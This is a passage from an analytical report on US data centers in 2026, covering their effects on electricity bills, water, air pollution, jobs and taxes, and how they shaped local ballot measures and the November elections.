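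These are scenarios rather than forecasts, since developers will probably abandon many of the projects. But the increase shrinks less than demand does. The wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents with only a quarter of the announced demand, compared with 1.12 cents with all of the demand.

The estimates are easier to compare as monthly costs for an average home, using the July 2026 price where a study gives a percentage.

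| Place and period | Source | Effect on residential price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019–2024 | Watten and colleagues | 3 to 6% lower | $4 to $10 less |
| Utilities in the Harvard and Pennsylvania paper, 2020–2025 | Nordqvist | 0.17 cents higher | $1.50 more |
| United States, MIT paper | EconoTimes | 2.1% higher | About $3 more |
| PJM, January–July 2026, capacity only | Utility Dive | About 1 cent higher | $9 more |
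| Texas, summer, modeled for 2030 | Zhou and colleagues | 1.28 to 2.26 cents higher | $11 to $20 more |

Outside PJM and Texas, many utilities own their power plants, and state regulators set prices to cover the cost. Households there have a better chance of benefiting from a data center, provided the utility has spare capacity and the data center pays more than it adds in costs. In 23 states, households spent a smaller share of their income on electricity in 2025 than in 2019. Georgia and Iowa, which both have many data centers, had some of the largest declines, though rising incomes may explain much of the change across these states.

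The cost rule matters in every region, but in Texas a rule that covers only transmission lines can't solve most of the problem. In the main case that Zhou and colleagues modeled, new transmission caused 32 percent of the increase and higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent. Leaving data centers out of the formula that divides transmission costs raised the total increase from 1.64 to 1.87 cents, while allowing new gas plants next to the data centers lowered it to 0.92 cents. Even if a large-load tariff charges a data center for all the transmission it needs, households may therefore still pay more because wholesale prices rise.

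Some proposals address market prices directly. The New York bill would charge data centers for any increase they cause, and PJM's monitor wants them to buy their capacity in a separate auction. PJM proposed a backstop auction in August 2026 to fill its shortage, but said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts, which protect other customers if a data center closes early or never reaches full size.

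Keeping a data center out of town does little to protect a household from higher market prices. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel 2026), from a Rutgers University project, answers "mostly not yet." That may be true of data centers within New Jersey, but the state's households buy capacity in the same regional market as Virginia's, so they share the cost of data center growth in Virginia even if their own towns refuse every proposal.

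## What a host community gains and loses

Data centers can raise electricity prices for people hundreds of miles away, but most of their other effects are local. A host community gains construction work and, if it taxes the equipment, a lot of revenue. It loses open land, and may lose clean air, quiet or spare water capacity, depending on how the operator powers and cools the site. States often do worse than counties because they give up sales tax to attract the projects.

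### Water

Evaporative cooling removes the servers' heat with water, for example by blowing warm air over wet pads. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid past the chips and loses very little of it, but the heat still has to leave the building. A dry cooler removes it with only fans and air, like a car radiator, while a cooling tower evaporates water.

A "closed-loop" data center can still need a lot of water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one under construction in Indiana that recirculates its cooling liquid. Its operator has secured 8 million gallons of water capacity a day because it plans to use evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. Gavin Baker's argument that closed loops sharply cut water use holds only if the last stage of cooling mostly works without evaporation.

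Dry cooling uses more electricity than water cooling. Technology companies say that water-cooled sites use 25 to 35 percent less than air-cooled ones, especially in summer, when the grid has the least spare capacity. The difference can be much smaller over a full year. Han and colleagues compared two Nevada sites owned by the same company and found that the mostly dry-cooled one used 6 to 10 percent more electricity for the same amount of computing.

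The extra electricity for dry cooling also takes water, because most power plants need cooling, but less than dry cooling saves. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) cites an estimate that AI data centers consume about 1.8 liters (half a gallon) of water on site for each kilowatt-hour their computers use. If dry cooling saved all of that and raised electricity use by 10 percent, power plants would consume about 0.05 gallons more for each of those kilowatt-hours, a tenth of what the site saved. This uses the average rate for power plants given in ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026). A town short of water would usually be better off with dry cooling, though the grid would have to supply more power on hot afternoons.

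Actual water use varies widely. Cooley and Shimabuku collected company and research figures for 65 data centers around the world, most of them probably large. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, about as much as 400 American homes, and the largest withdrew 3.9 million. About three quarters of the water at a typical site evaporated or otherwise never returned to its source. Cooley and Shimabuku found that large data centers withdraw far more water than most commercial customers. Industry representatives have said that most data centers use no more than a large office building, which may be true of small ones.

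ITIF cites a federal estimate that US data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023 and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion. Together that was less than 1 percent of the country's water consumption. The water used for electricity includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, and much of it may come from other river basins. Opponents overstate the local effect when they add this indirect use to what a data center takes from the town's own supply.

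Data centers use a small share of the country's water, but one can still need more than a town can supply, because water utilities can't easily bring in water from far away. Han and colleagues found that a data center's water use on its busiest day is often six times its daily average. At that ratio, the median site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data would need about 730,000 gallons on its busiest day. In the Environmental Protection Agency's most recent national survey, from 2006, the average utility serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 840,000 gallons of spare treatment capacity a day. A typical data center could take most of that in a hot week, when residents are also watering their gardens. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water" in response to a data center's request for 6 million gallons a day.

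In a dry basin, the water supply may also run short. Water that evaporates from a cooling tower is no longer available to other users nearby, while ordinary customers of public water systems return far more of what they take. The environmental nonprofit Ceres estimated that data center growth could increase water stress in Phoenix by as much as 32 percent, ESG Dive reported. The same data center would strain its water source much less if it were beside Lake Michigan, though it could still overload the treatment plant.

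Developers sometimes pay to upgrade local water systems. One in Wisconsin spent more than $100 million on upgrades after requesting 1.2 million gallons of water a day, and a technology company has promised up to $400 million for public water systems near its Louisiana campus. Residents may end up with better pipes. New water sources are harder to provide, since finding one and bringing it into service can take 20 years.

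### Exhaust from turbines and generators

Most data centers buy power from the grid, so most of their air pollution comes from power plants elsewhere, and residents of a host community may breathe very little of it. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that this pollution, including greenhouse gases, causes about $25 billion in damage a year, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion.

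Diesel backup generators are the usual source of on-site air pollution. Operators typically test each one monthly and run it for 50 to 150 hours a year, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025). The study estimates that routine testing of ten 2.5-megawatt generators releases about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The generators planned for Port Washington total 87 megawatts, so at the same rate per megawatt they would release about 42 metric tons a year, though cleaner engines or fewer tests would reduce that.

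One modeling study estimated the health cost of Northern Virginia's backup generators at $220 million to $300 million a year. The blogger Masley accepted that data centers cause real local pollution problems but found this estimate implausible. A rough check supports that view. If a ton of nitrogen oxides did as much damage there as researchers have estimated for xAI's turbines near Memphis, causing $220 million in damage would require testing about 18 gigawatts of generators for 100 hours each. That is almost as much as PJM's forecast for data center demand across its whole region in 2028. Diesel soot and a denser population would reduce the generator capacity needed, perhaps by a lot, so the study's estimate could still be the right order of magnitude.

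#### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Gas turbines that power a data center around the clock pollute much more than generators that mostly sit idle. The best-documented case is Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX acquired in 2026. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) linked xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, to surges in pollution in a historically Black part of the city. A 2025 permit for the site required 15 turbines to use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

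xAI's second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its main power site is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators had decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines without federal clean air permits. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reported that state regulators counted 69 that month, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. The NAACP sued in April, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security.

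*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellites to measure the turbines' effect on air quality. From April to July 2026, the difference between nitrogen dioxide levels within about 3 miles of the turbines and levels 6 to 12 miles away was greater than on the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. The increase equaled 49 percent of the earlier average near the site. No other location among 656 in American cities had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020. The increase extended downwind and grew as xAI added turbines, and two nearby power plants could not account for it. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Two thirds of them live in Tennessee, and three quarters of them are Black. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is about 15 miles away.

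Because the satellites measured only pollution, the researchers had to estimate deaths. They calculated emissions based on the types of turbine and how much they ran, modeled how the gases turn into fine particles as they travel, and applied known links between such particles and mortality. The result was about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million. Using a more recent study of the link between particles and death would nearly double the number. The estimate leaves out smog, soot emitted directly by the turbines, and harm from nitrogen dioxide itself, such as childhood asthma.

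About half of the modeled deaths occur more than 90 miles away, and only 18 percent are in Mississippi. Neighbors breathe the highest concentrations of nitrogen dioxide, but the particles reach far more people. The local death toll is therefore smaller than some opponents might assume, and Mississippi has little reason to prevent the deaths outside its borders.

Turbines without SCR produced 78 percent of the site's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides, and adding it to them would prevent about 88 percent of the estimated deaths. Qiang and colleagues calculated that the health benefits of SCR on a new turbine take nine or ten years to match its cost, but Mississippi authorized most of the turbines for only about a year. Under the state's deadlines, the cleaner turbines must leave first.

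Supporters can point to the same study's finding that, with sulfur dioxide and soot included, the fleet did about as much damage per megawatt-hour as ordinary grid power, which still comes partly from coal. With SCR it would do less. But people in Southaven and south Memphis live next to the turbines, and a comparison with the grid average doesn't show how much the pollution harms them.

Few sites are like Southaven. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* counts about 4 million people living within a mile of 550 data centers that have environmental permits. Those neighborhoods have dirtier air than is typical, but many data centers are near highways and industry, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the pollution the data centers cause.

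### Noise, heat and farmland

Noise in Southaven also comes largely from the turbines. Gaffney described a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves, which a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle. Children in one nearby house said it kept them awake. A data center that runs on grid power has no turbines, but its fans and chillers can still disturb people who live close by. The noise residents hear depends more on the equipment and how far away they live than on the size of the campus.

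The effect of a data center's heat on local temperatures is harder to judge. At full power, a 1.3-gigawatt campus such as Port Washington's would release about that much heat, roughly what average sunlight delivers to 2,000 acres in that part of Wisconsin. Wind disperses the heat, so any warming is probably strongest close to the buildings. Dry cooling puts more of the heat straight into the air than evaporative cooling, which carries much of it off as water vapor.

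Concern that data centers threaten the national food supply is overstated. If companies built all of the roughly 1,500 planned data centers and each took 618 acres, the amount Vantage's affiliate bought in Port Washington in June 2025, they would cover about 0.1 percent of American farmland. Most would take much less land than that. Losing farmland matters more to local farmers who rent fields or hope to buy them, because developers can pay several times what the land is worth for crops.

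### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Most of the jobs come during construction, as Turner Lee told Brookings, and running a finished data center may take only several dozen people. Many of them are cleaners and security guards rather than engineers. The $550 million mill project in Jay, Maine, was a relatively good offer, with more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. If construction lasted two years, the permanent jobs would take 16 years to provide as much work as the temporary ones.

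Trump's claim that "the jobs are enormous" is true of construction but misleading about the jobs that remain afterward. In Texas, a company can qualify for the tax exemption for large data centers by creating 40 jobs and investing $500 million, or $12.5 million per job. Public Citizen (2026) argued that this was not many jobs for the money. Opponents also exaggerate if they say there are no lasting jobs, since 100 steady jobs would mean a lot in a town that has lost its mill.

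Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers. Operators that used its sales tax exemption reported 9,395 jobs, 1,610 of them new, in the latest year covered by the state's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). They invested $48.6 billion that year and saved $1.94 billion in tax, about $207,000 per job. At that price, jobs are a poor justification for the exemption, though it may also bring in construction work and property tax.

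Data center companies don't always create the jobs they promise. Cobler (2026) reports in *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* that by July, Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified for the break. Six of those 20 had broken the terms, at least four by creating too few jobs. Companies that miss the targets must repay the tax, but they have five years to meet them, so a town might wait that long to learn whether it will get the jobs.

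Opponents often say they also fear that AI will take people's jobs. A town that refuses a data center gives up the jobs on the site, but the same models would probably run somewhere else, so the town's other workers would be about as exposed to AI as before unless enough refusals slowed AI down everywhere. The claim that "data centers destroy jobs" combines a data center's effect on local jobs with AI's effect on jobs in general, which makes it impossible to check either.

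### Loudoun County's tax revenue

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has gained more from data centers than almost any other place. It taxes land and buildings at $0.805 per $100 of assessed value and business equipment, including servers, at $4.15. A billion dollars' worth of servers brings in $41.5 million a year, about five times as much as a billion dollars' worth of buildings. Data centers provide 45 percent of local taxes in the county's 2027 budget and 69 percent of the growth, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). To replace that money, the county would have to collect about 82 percent more from other taxpayers or spend much less.

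Residents have seen some of the benefit. Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* credits data centers with paying for schools and services while the county lowered its property tax rate over a decade. The county kept the rate steady for 2026, but the average homeowner's bill was still set to rise by about $141 because home values had increased, Blue Ridge Leader reported. The county cut its vehicle tax to offset the increase.

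Relying heavily on one industry is risky because servers lose value quickly and companies may not replace them. In 2023 Loudoun created a reserve fund for swings in data center revenue. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* lists a $47.7 million contribution to the fund.

Smaller counties can benefit too. Louisa County, Virginia, cut its personal property tax rate by 15 percent, from $2.43 to $2.07 per $100, and a speaker at the county's meeting estimated that the county had already saved 60 percent of the cost of a new elementary school, according to Cville Right Now. The gain depends on what the community taxes and how much it gives away. Port Washington must first use the extra property tax to repay Vantage for infrastructure. In Oregon, local abatements saved Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta $616 million between 2016 and 2025. Even without an abatement,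 assessors can value a data center too low. Critics have accused Fulton County, Georgia, of doing this, according to AJC (2026).

### What states give up

Sales tax exemptions for data centers cost the public more over time. A company pays no sales tax on its servers when it opens a data center, and often none when it replaces them a few years later. Several states lost far more revenue than they had expected, according to AutoInformed's summary of a 2026 report by the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First, which compiled state figures.

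| State | Recent revenue loss | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion, projected for fiscal 2026 | About $330 million, the previous projection for that year |
| Virginia | $1.6 billion for the state in fiscal 2025, or $1.9 billion with local losses | About $1.5 million a year, the original forecast |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion in 2025 | $555 million, the loss in 2024 |
| Texas | $1 billion in fiscal 2025 | About $130 million, the 2023 forecast for 2025 |

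The original Virginia forecast comes from MultiState, and the Texas forecast from AJC. A larger Texas figure of about $3.2 billion also circulates, but it covers a two-year budget. When Texas lawmakers created the exemption in 2013, they expected it to cost at most $14 million over two years (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the comptroller's office forecast a cost of nearly $1.8 billion a year by 2030. The office has since told lawmakers that its next estimate will be significantly higher.

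Tax breaks for a single project can also be very large. Meta's $10 billion data center in Louisiana is getting $3.3 billion in tax breaks (Angelo 2026, *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center*).

Defenders of the exemption object to calling all this a loss. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, so data centers are getting ordinary treatment. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't show how ending the exemption would change a state's revenue. The state loses the full amount of the exempted tax if every company would have built there anyway, but if they would all have gone elsewhere, it loses nothing and gains whatever other taxes they pay. The actual loss is probably somewhere in between, and it may be getting closer to the full amount now that developers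 care so much about finding power.

A county can gain tax revenue from the same servers that cost its state money. Virginia's report implies that the state's sales tax exemption saves companies about 5.9 percent of the price of their equipment, or $59 million on $1 billion of servers. Most of that would have gone to the state. Loudoun collects $41.5 million a year for every $1 billion of assessed value, though the assessment falls as the servers age. When the company replaces them, the county's tax base recovers and the state gives up sales tax again. Masley put local tax revenue in Northern Virginia's two biggest data center counties at about $1.2 billion a year. Taxpayers across Virginia, including those in counties with no data centers, share the cost of the $1.6 billion that the state forgoes.

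This conflict has begun to affect state politics. Virginia's legislature ended its 2026 regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment, and Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, paused new applications to his state's program. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* supports ending Virginia's exemption even though Loudoun profits so much from data centers. County officials have less reason to agree, since the county collects the property tax and the state loses most of the sales tax.

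## Did data centers decide votes in November 2026?

Data centers lost almost every local vote about them on November 3. *Data Center Doldrums*, by the pollster Alex Lundry (2026), reports that voters in ten states decided 47 such measures, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. The effect on races for Congress and governor was smaller and is hard to separate from a strong Democratic year and anger about living costs. Data centers may still have tipped a close race such as Ohio's Senate election.

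### The local measures

Across all 47 measures, the restricting side took 73 percent of about 260,000 votes, and its median result was 77 percent. Most of the electorates were small, but a few larger places voted the same way. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent of more than 10,000 ballots favored restrictions. In Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, 83 percent voted to lock in an existing ban, with some ballots still uncounted when Lundry wrote. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by two to one and recalled the mayor and two other commissioners for approving one for Meta, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026).

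These places were not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, Mahoney reported, so many of the places already had organized opponents. But the NBC and CBS exit polls each found that 76 percent of voters nationwide opposed a data center in their community, which suggests that these places weren't very unusual.

#### Why others counted 41 or 45

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reported 45 measures, using Lundry's own tracker. The total was probably 45 rather than 47 because officials were still counting votes in two of the contests that week.

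CNBC counted 41 measures, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and so did Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Lundry used a fairly broad definition. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes rules that residents wrote to stop a data center even if the text never mentions one. Both totals include 21 measures in Ohio, so Lundry's six extra measures must come from other states. Some may be in Maine, where Lundry counted seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia listed three.

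Ballotpedia also reported that limits won in 46 of 47 measures. Those 47 include the 41 measures from November 3 and six from earlier in the year, according to EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026).

#### How the question affected the result

Lundry sorted the measures by type and averaged the restricting side's share in each group.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restricting side |
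|---|---|---|
| A bond requirement for data centers that seek a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on process that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

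Lundry concluded that voters reject a data center they can picture, but that votes on procedure are much closer. In Grove City, Ohio, a requirement for public votes on big developments passed with 55 percent. Sprigg Township, Ohio, could influence a developer's plans for a former power plant site only by adopting zoning, and just 53 percent of voters agreed to do so. Some rural voters who dislike data centers probably dislike zoning too.

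The averages somewhat exaggerate the effect of wording. The side favoring restrictions averaged 76 percent in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64 percent in the nine that didn't. Without Harwood, North Dakota, the lower figure rises to about 69 percent, so one small town accounts for nearly half of the gap. Four of the six votes on specific projects were in one city, Wilmington. Each community voted on its own question, so those that voted on a specific project may already have been angrier.

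Voters voted against data centers whether that required a yes or a no. All 13 measures in which a yes vote would have allowed or endorsed data centers failed. In nearly all the others, a yes vote meant restricting data centers, and those measures passed.

#### Wilmington, Ohio

In February 2026, Wilmington's city council rezoned about 546 acres in four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Residents petitioned for a referendum. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35 percent of the turnout in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529 on March 20, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The number filed was equal to nearly half of that turnout, which was about 3,200.

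The petition put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn each rezoning. With no immediate project to lose, they gave up little by doing so, but they did prevent another developer from using the same zoning. The council had approved the rezonings a few months earlier, so the result also shows how far a council can be from its voters.

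#### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood voted 325 to 105 against a city charter amendment that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, noted that the amendment would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Harwood therefore voted against extra steps for several kinds of future projects, although many headlines described the result as a vote in favor of data centers.

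Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the rules would be a financial burden for such a small city and could affect other businesses. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against the measure. The measure's sponsors, Voices of Harwood, also blamed a rewritten ballot summary. One of them, Michael Swartz, said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Swartz had an interest in blaming the summary, but the campaign and the wording both fit the result better than enthusiasm for data centers does.

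### Did Trump voters support the restrictions?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these results with the same towns' 2024 presidential vote, which would best show whether support for restrictions crossed party lines. The size of the majorities is still some evidence. If 60 percent of a town's voters had backed Trump, an 80 percent vote for restrictions would need the support of at least two thirds of them, even if everyone else favored restrictions.

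In the national CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. At those rates, a town whose voters were 60 percent Republican, 30 percent Democratic and 10 percent independent would be 71 percent opposed, close to the 73 percent that the restricting side won overall. Landslides of this size therefore don't require unusually liberal towns.

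### Candidates who ran against data centers

In Ohio's special Senate election, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio," and won by about five points. Democrat Amy Acton won the governor's race.

Texas Democrats did even better against expectations. Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a data center moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). James Talarico, who wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, won a Senate seat. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural people had noticed the state giving billions to data centers while saying it had no money for their schools. But by Election Day Abbott had frozen grid approvals and told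 the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits, so voters could have expected a pause from either candidate.

In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after linking data centers to the cost of living. One of his last campaign stops was in Ypsilanti Township, where residents are fighting a data center proposed by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. He supported a local moratorium. Georgia's next governor, the Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause on construction. Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Janet Mills as governor of Maine, has also called for one in her state.

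Georgia also elected members of its Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. Democrats had won two of the five seats in 2025 special elections, in which the effect of data centers on electricity bills was a major issue. In November they kept those seats and won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. This is perhaps the best evidence that data centers influenced an election for office, because the commission has direct power over bills. But some voters probably just chose Democrats in every race.

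Almost all of these winners were Democrats in a year when their party won both chambers of Congress, so their victories alone are weak evidence that data centers decided votes. Many would probably have won without mentioning the issue. A better test would compare them with similar Democrats who ignored data centers, or compare Republicans who campaigned against data centers with Republicans who didn't.

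The results also don't mean that opposition has become a purely Democratic cause. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Husted still received nearly half of the Senate vote. If the poll represents the people who voted, at least one voter in six both favored a ban and chose Husted. Republicans can vote against data centers in a local measure without helping a Democrat, but a Senate vote also involves abortion, taxes and control of Congress.

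Opposition to data centers could still become partisan, as opposition to fracking did, if Democrats keep campaigning against data centers and winning. Republican politicians could also compete for voters who oppose them, as Senator Josh Hawley did by calling for a federal moratorium. EconoTimes reported that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida credited some of the Democrats' gains to their raising questions about AI.

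### What pro-AI money achieved

The technology industry could also influence the results through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs tied to cryptocurrency and AI spent $250 million on the midterms, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for the AI groups.

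The crypto and AI industries' side lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

The largest loss was in Ohio, where the industries spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate. Nearly all of the money came from cryptocurrency donors, who cared mostly about financial regulation, so Brown's victory wasn't simply a defeat for data center companies. Build American AI, the advocacy group that had prepared to defend data centers, also spent heavily in Ohio, according to Ruddock.

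AI groups lost their largest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival network that favors AI regulation (and is separate from the polling firm of the same name), called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

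However, the AI groups had mostly avoided contested general-election races. These races received only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept. Leading the Future, the largest pro-AI network, had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

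Leading the Future and Public First had been much more active in the primaries, where they spent a combined $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of this on a single House race in New York City, for or against Alex Bores, a Democrat who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost, so pro-AI money may work better in a primary, where voters can't simply choose by party, though one race isn't much evidence. The November losses show that the money didn't overcome a year that favored Democrats, but not that voters were punishing candidates for taking it.

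### How many voters cared

A person can oppose data centers and still vote entirely on another issue, such as inflation. Estimates of the share of people who took data centers into account range from 3 to 57 percent, depending mostly on the question asked.

| Survey | What voters answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
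| AP Voter Poll | How much AI data centers mattered | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, other half | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all, then how much | 33% said they did |
| TrueDot | The most important issue in their vote, from a list of 15 | 3% chose data centers |

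NBC and AP found nearly the same share of people who called the issue crucial. NBC's often-quoted 56 percent also counts people who considered it a major factor. NBC asked about AI and data centers together, so the figure includes people who worried about chatbots or jobs and gave little thought to data centers.

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters, dated October 29. The company wants to build data centers and benefits if politicians believe few voters care about them, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The most useful part of the survey is an experiment that requires little trust in the sponsor.

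TrueDot divided the sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote.

The two groups differed only by chance, and with nearly 1,000 people in each, chance would usually produce a gap of only about 4 points. Most of the 24-point gap must therefore come from how the question was asked. People who hear "how much did this matter?" tend to assume it should have mattered at least a little. NBC's question was closer to the direct version, so its 56 percent is probably too high as well.

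The lower figure may be an underestimate. Some people may have answered no to a yes-or-no question because it seemed to ask whether data centers had changed their vote. Asking people to name one issue out of 15 can also miss an issue that influences many of them but is nobody's top concern.

A secondary issue can still decide a close race. Brown won by about five points, so data centers could have decided the election by moving about 2.5 percent of voters from Husted to him. If the issue influenced a third of Ohio voters, as in TrueDot's lower national figure, about one in 13 of them would have had to switch. That is possible, but Democrats oppose data centers most strongly, so many of the voters who cared would have supported Brown anyway.

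### Living costs or data centers?

Lundry thinks November was an "affordability election" and data centers were its visible part. Unlike grocery prices, a data center campus next to their subdivision is something people can vote against, especially if they think it will raise their power bill.

The surveys mostly suggest that other issues mattered more to voters than data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 89 percent of voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor and 90 percent said the same of government corruption, compared with 56 percent for AI and data centers. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked above AI and data centers. When TrueDot asked what Washington should work on in 2027, 38 percent chose the economy, 27 percent grocery costs and 10 percent data centers.

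Others saw data centers as a main cause of the result. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against them "one of the top issues of the 2026 election," quoted by Stanciuc. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that voters' anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Casar's party benefits from this interpretation, as OpenAI does from the opposite one. Chow's claim is easier to defend because an issue can help a party win without being the main reason it won.

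The two explanations overlap because of electricity bills. Someone who voted against an incumbent over a bill they blamed on a data center was voting about both living costs and data centers. Higher bills were the most common worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey, at 23 percent, compared with 15 percent for harms from AI. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door.

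In much of the country, such a voter would have been wrong to blame the data center for most of the increase. But voters act on what they believe, and a candidate who promised to restrain data centers offered something concrete to people who felt financially strained.

Voters also cited reasons other than cost. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organize the successful campaign for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told the Ohio Capital Journal that she didn't oppose AI or development in general. She blamed tax breaks and the lack of local input for much of the backlash, and thought there would have been less opposition if companies had treated communities fairly from the start.

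## Do local refusals slow the national build-out?

By late 2026, local governments and residents had stopped dozens of proposed data centers, but this had little visible effect on how much capacity companies were building. Most of the refused projects were at an early stage and would not have opened before about 2028, so a larger effect could still appear. For now, electric power limits construction more than local opposition does.

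### How many places restrict data centers

Counts of local efforts to restrict data centers in the summer of 2026 range from 54 to 632, mainly because the compilers count different things. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, identified 54 local moratoriums in July, according to S&P Global. The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, found 76 places that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Heatmap Pro's August count of more than 530 counties and municipalities, which NationofChange reported, also includes places that restrict data centers without banning them. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the highest number, 632 jurisdictions in September, from GatherGov, a company that searches the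 agendas and minutes of local government meetings.

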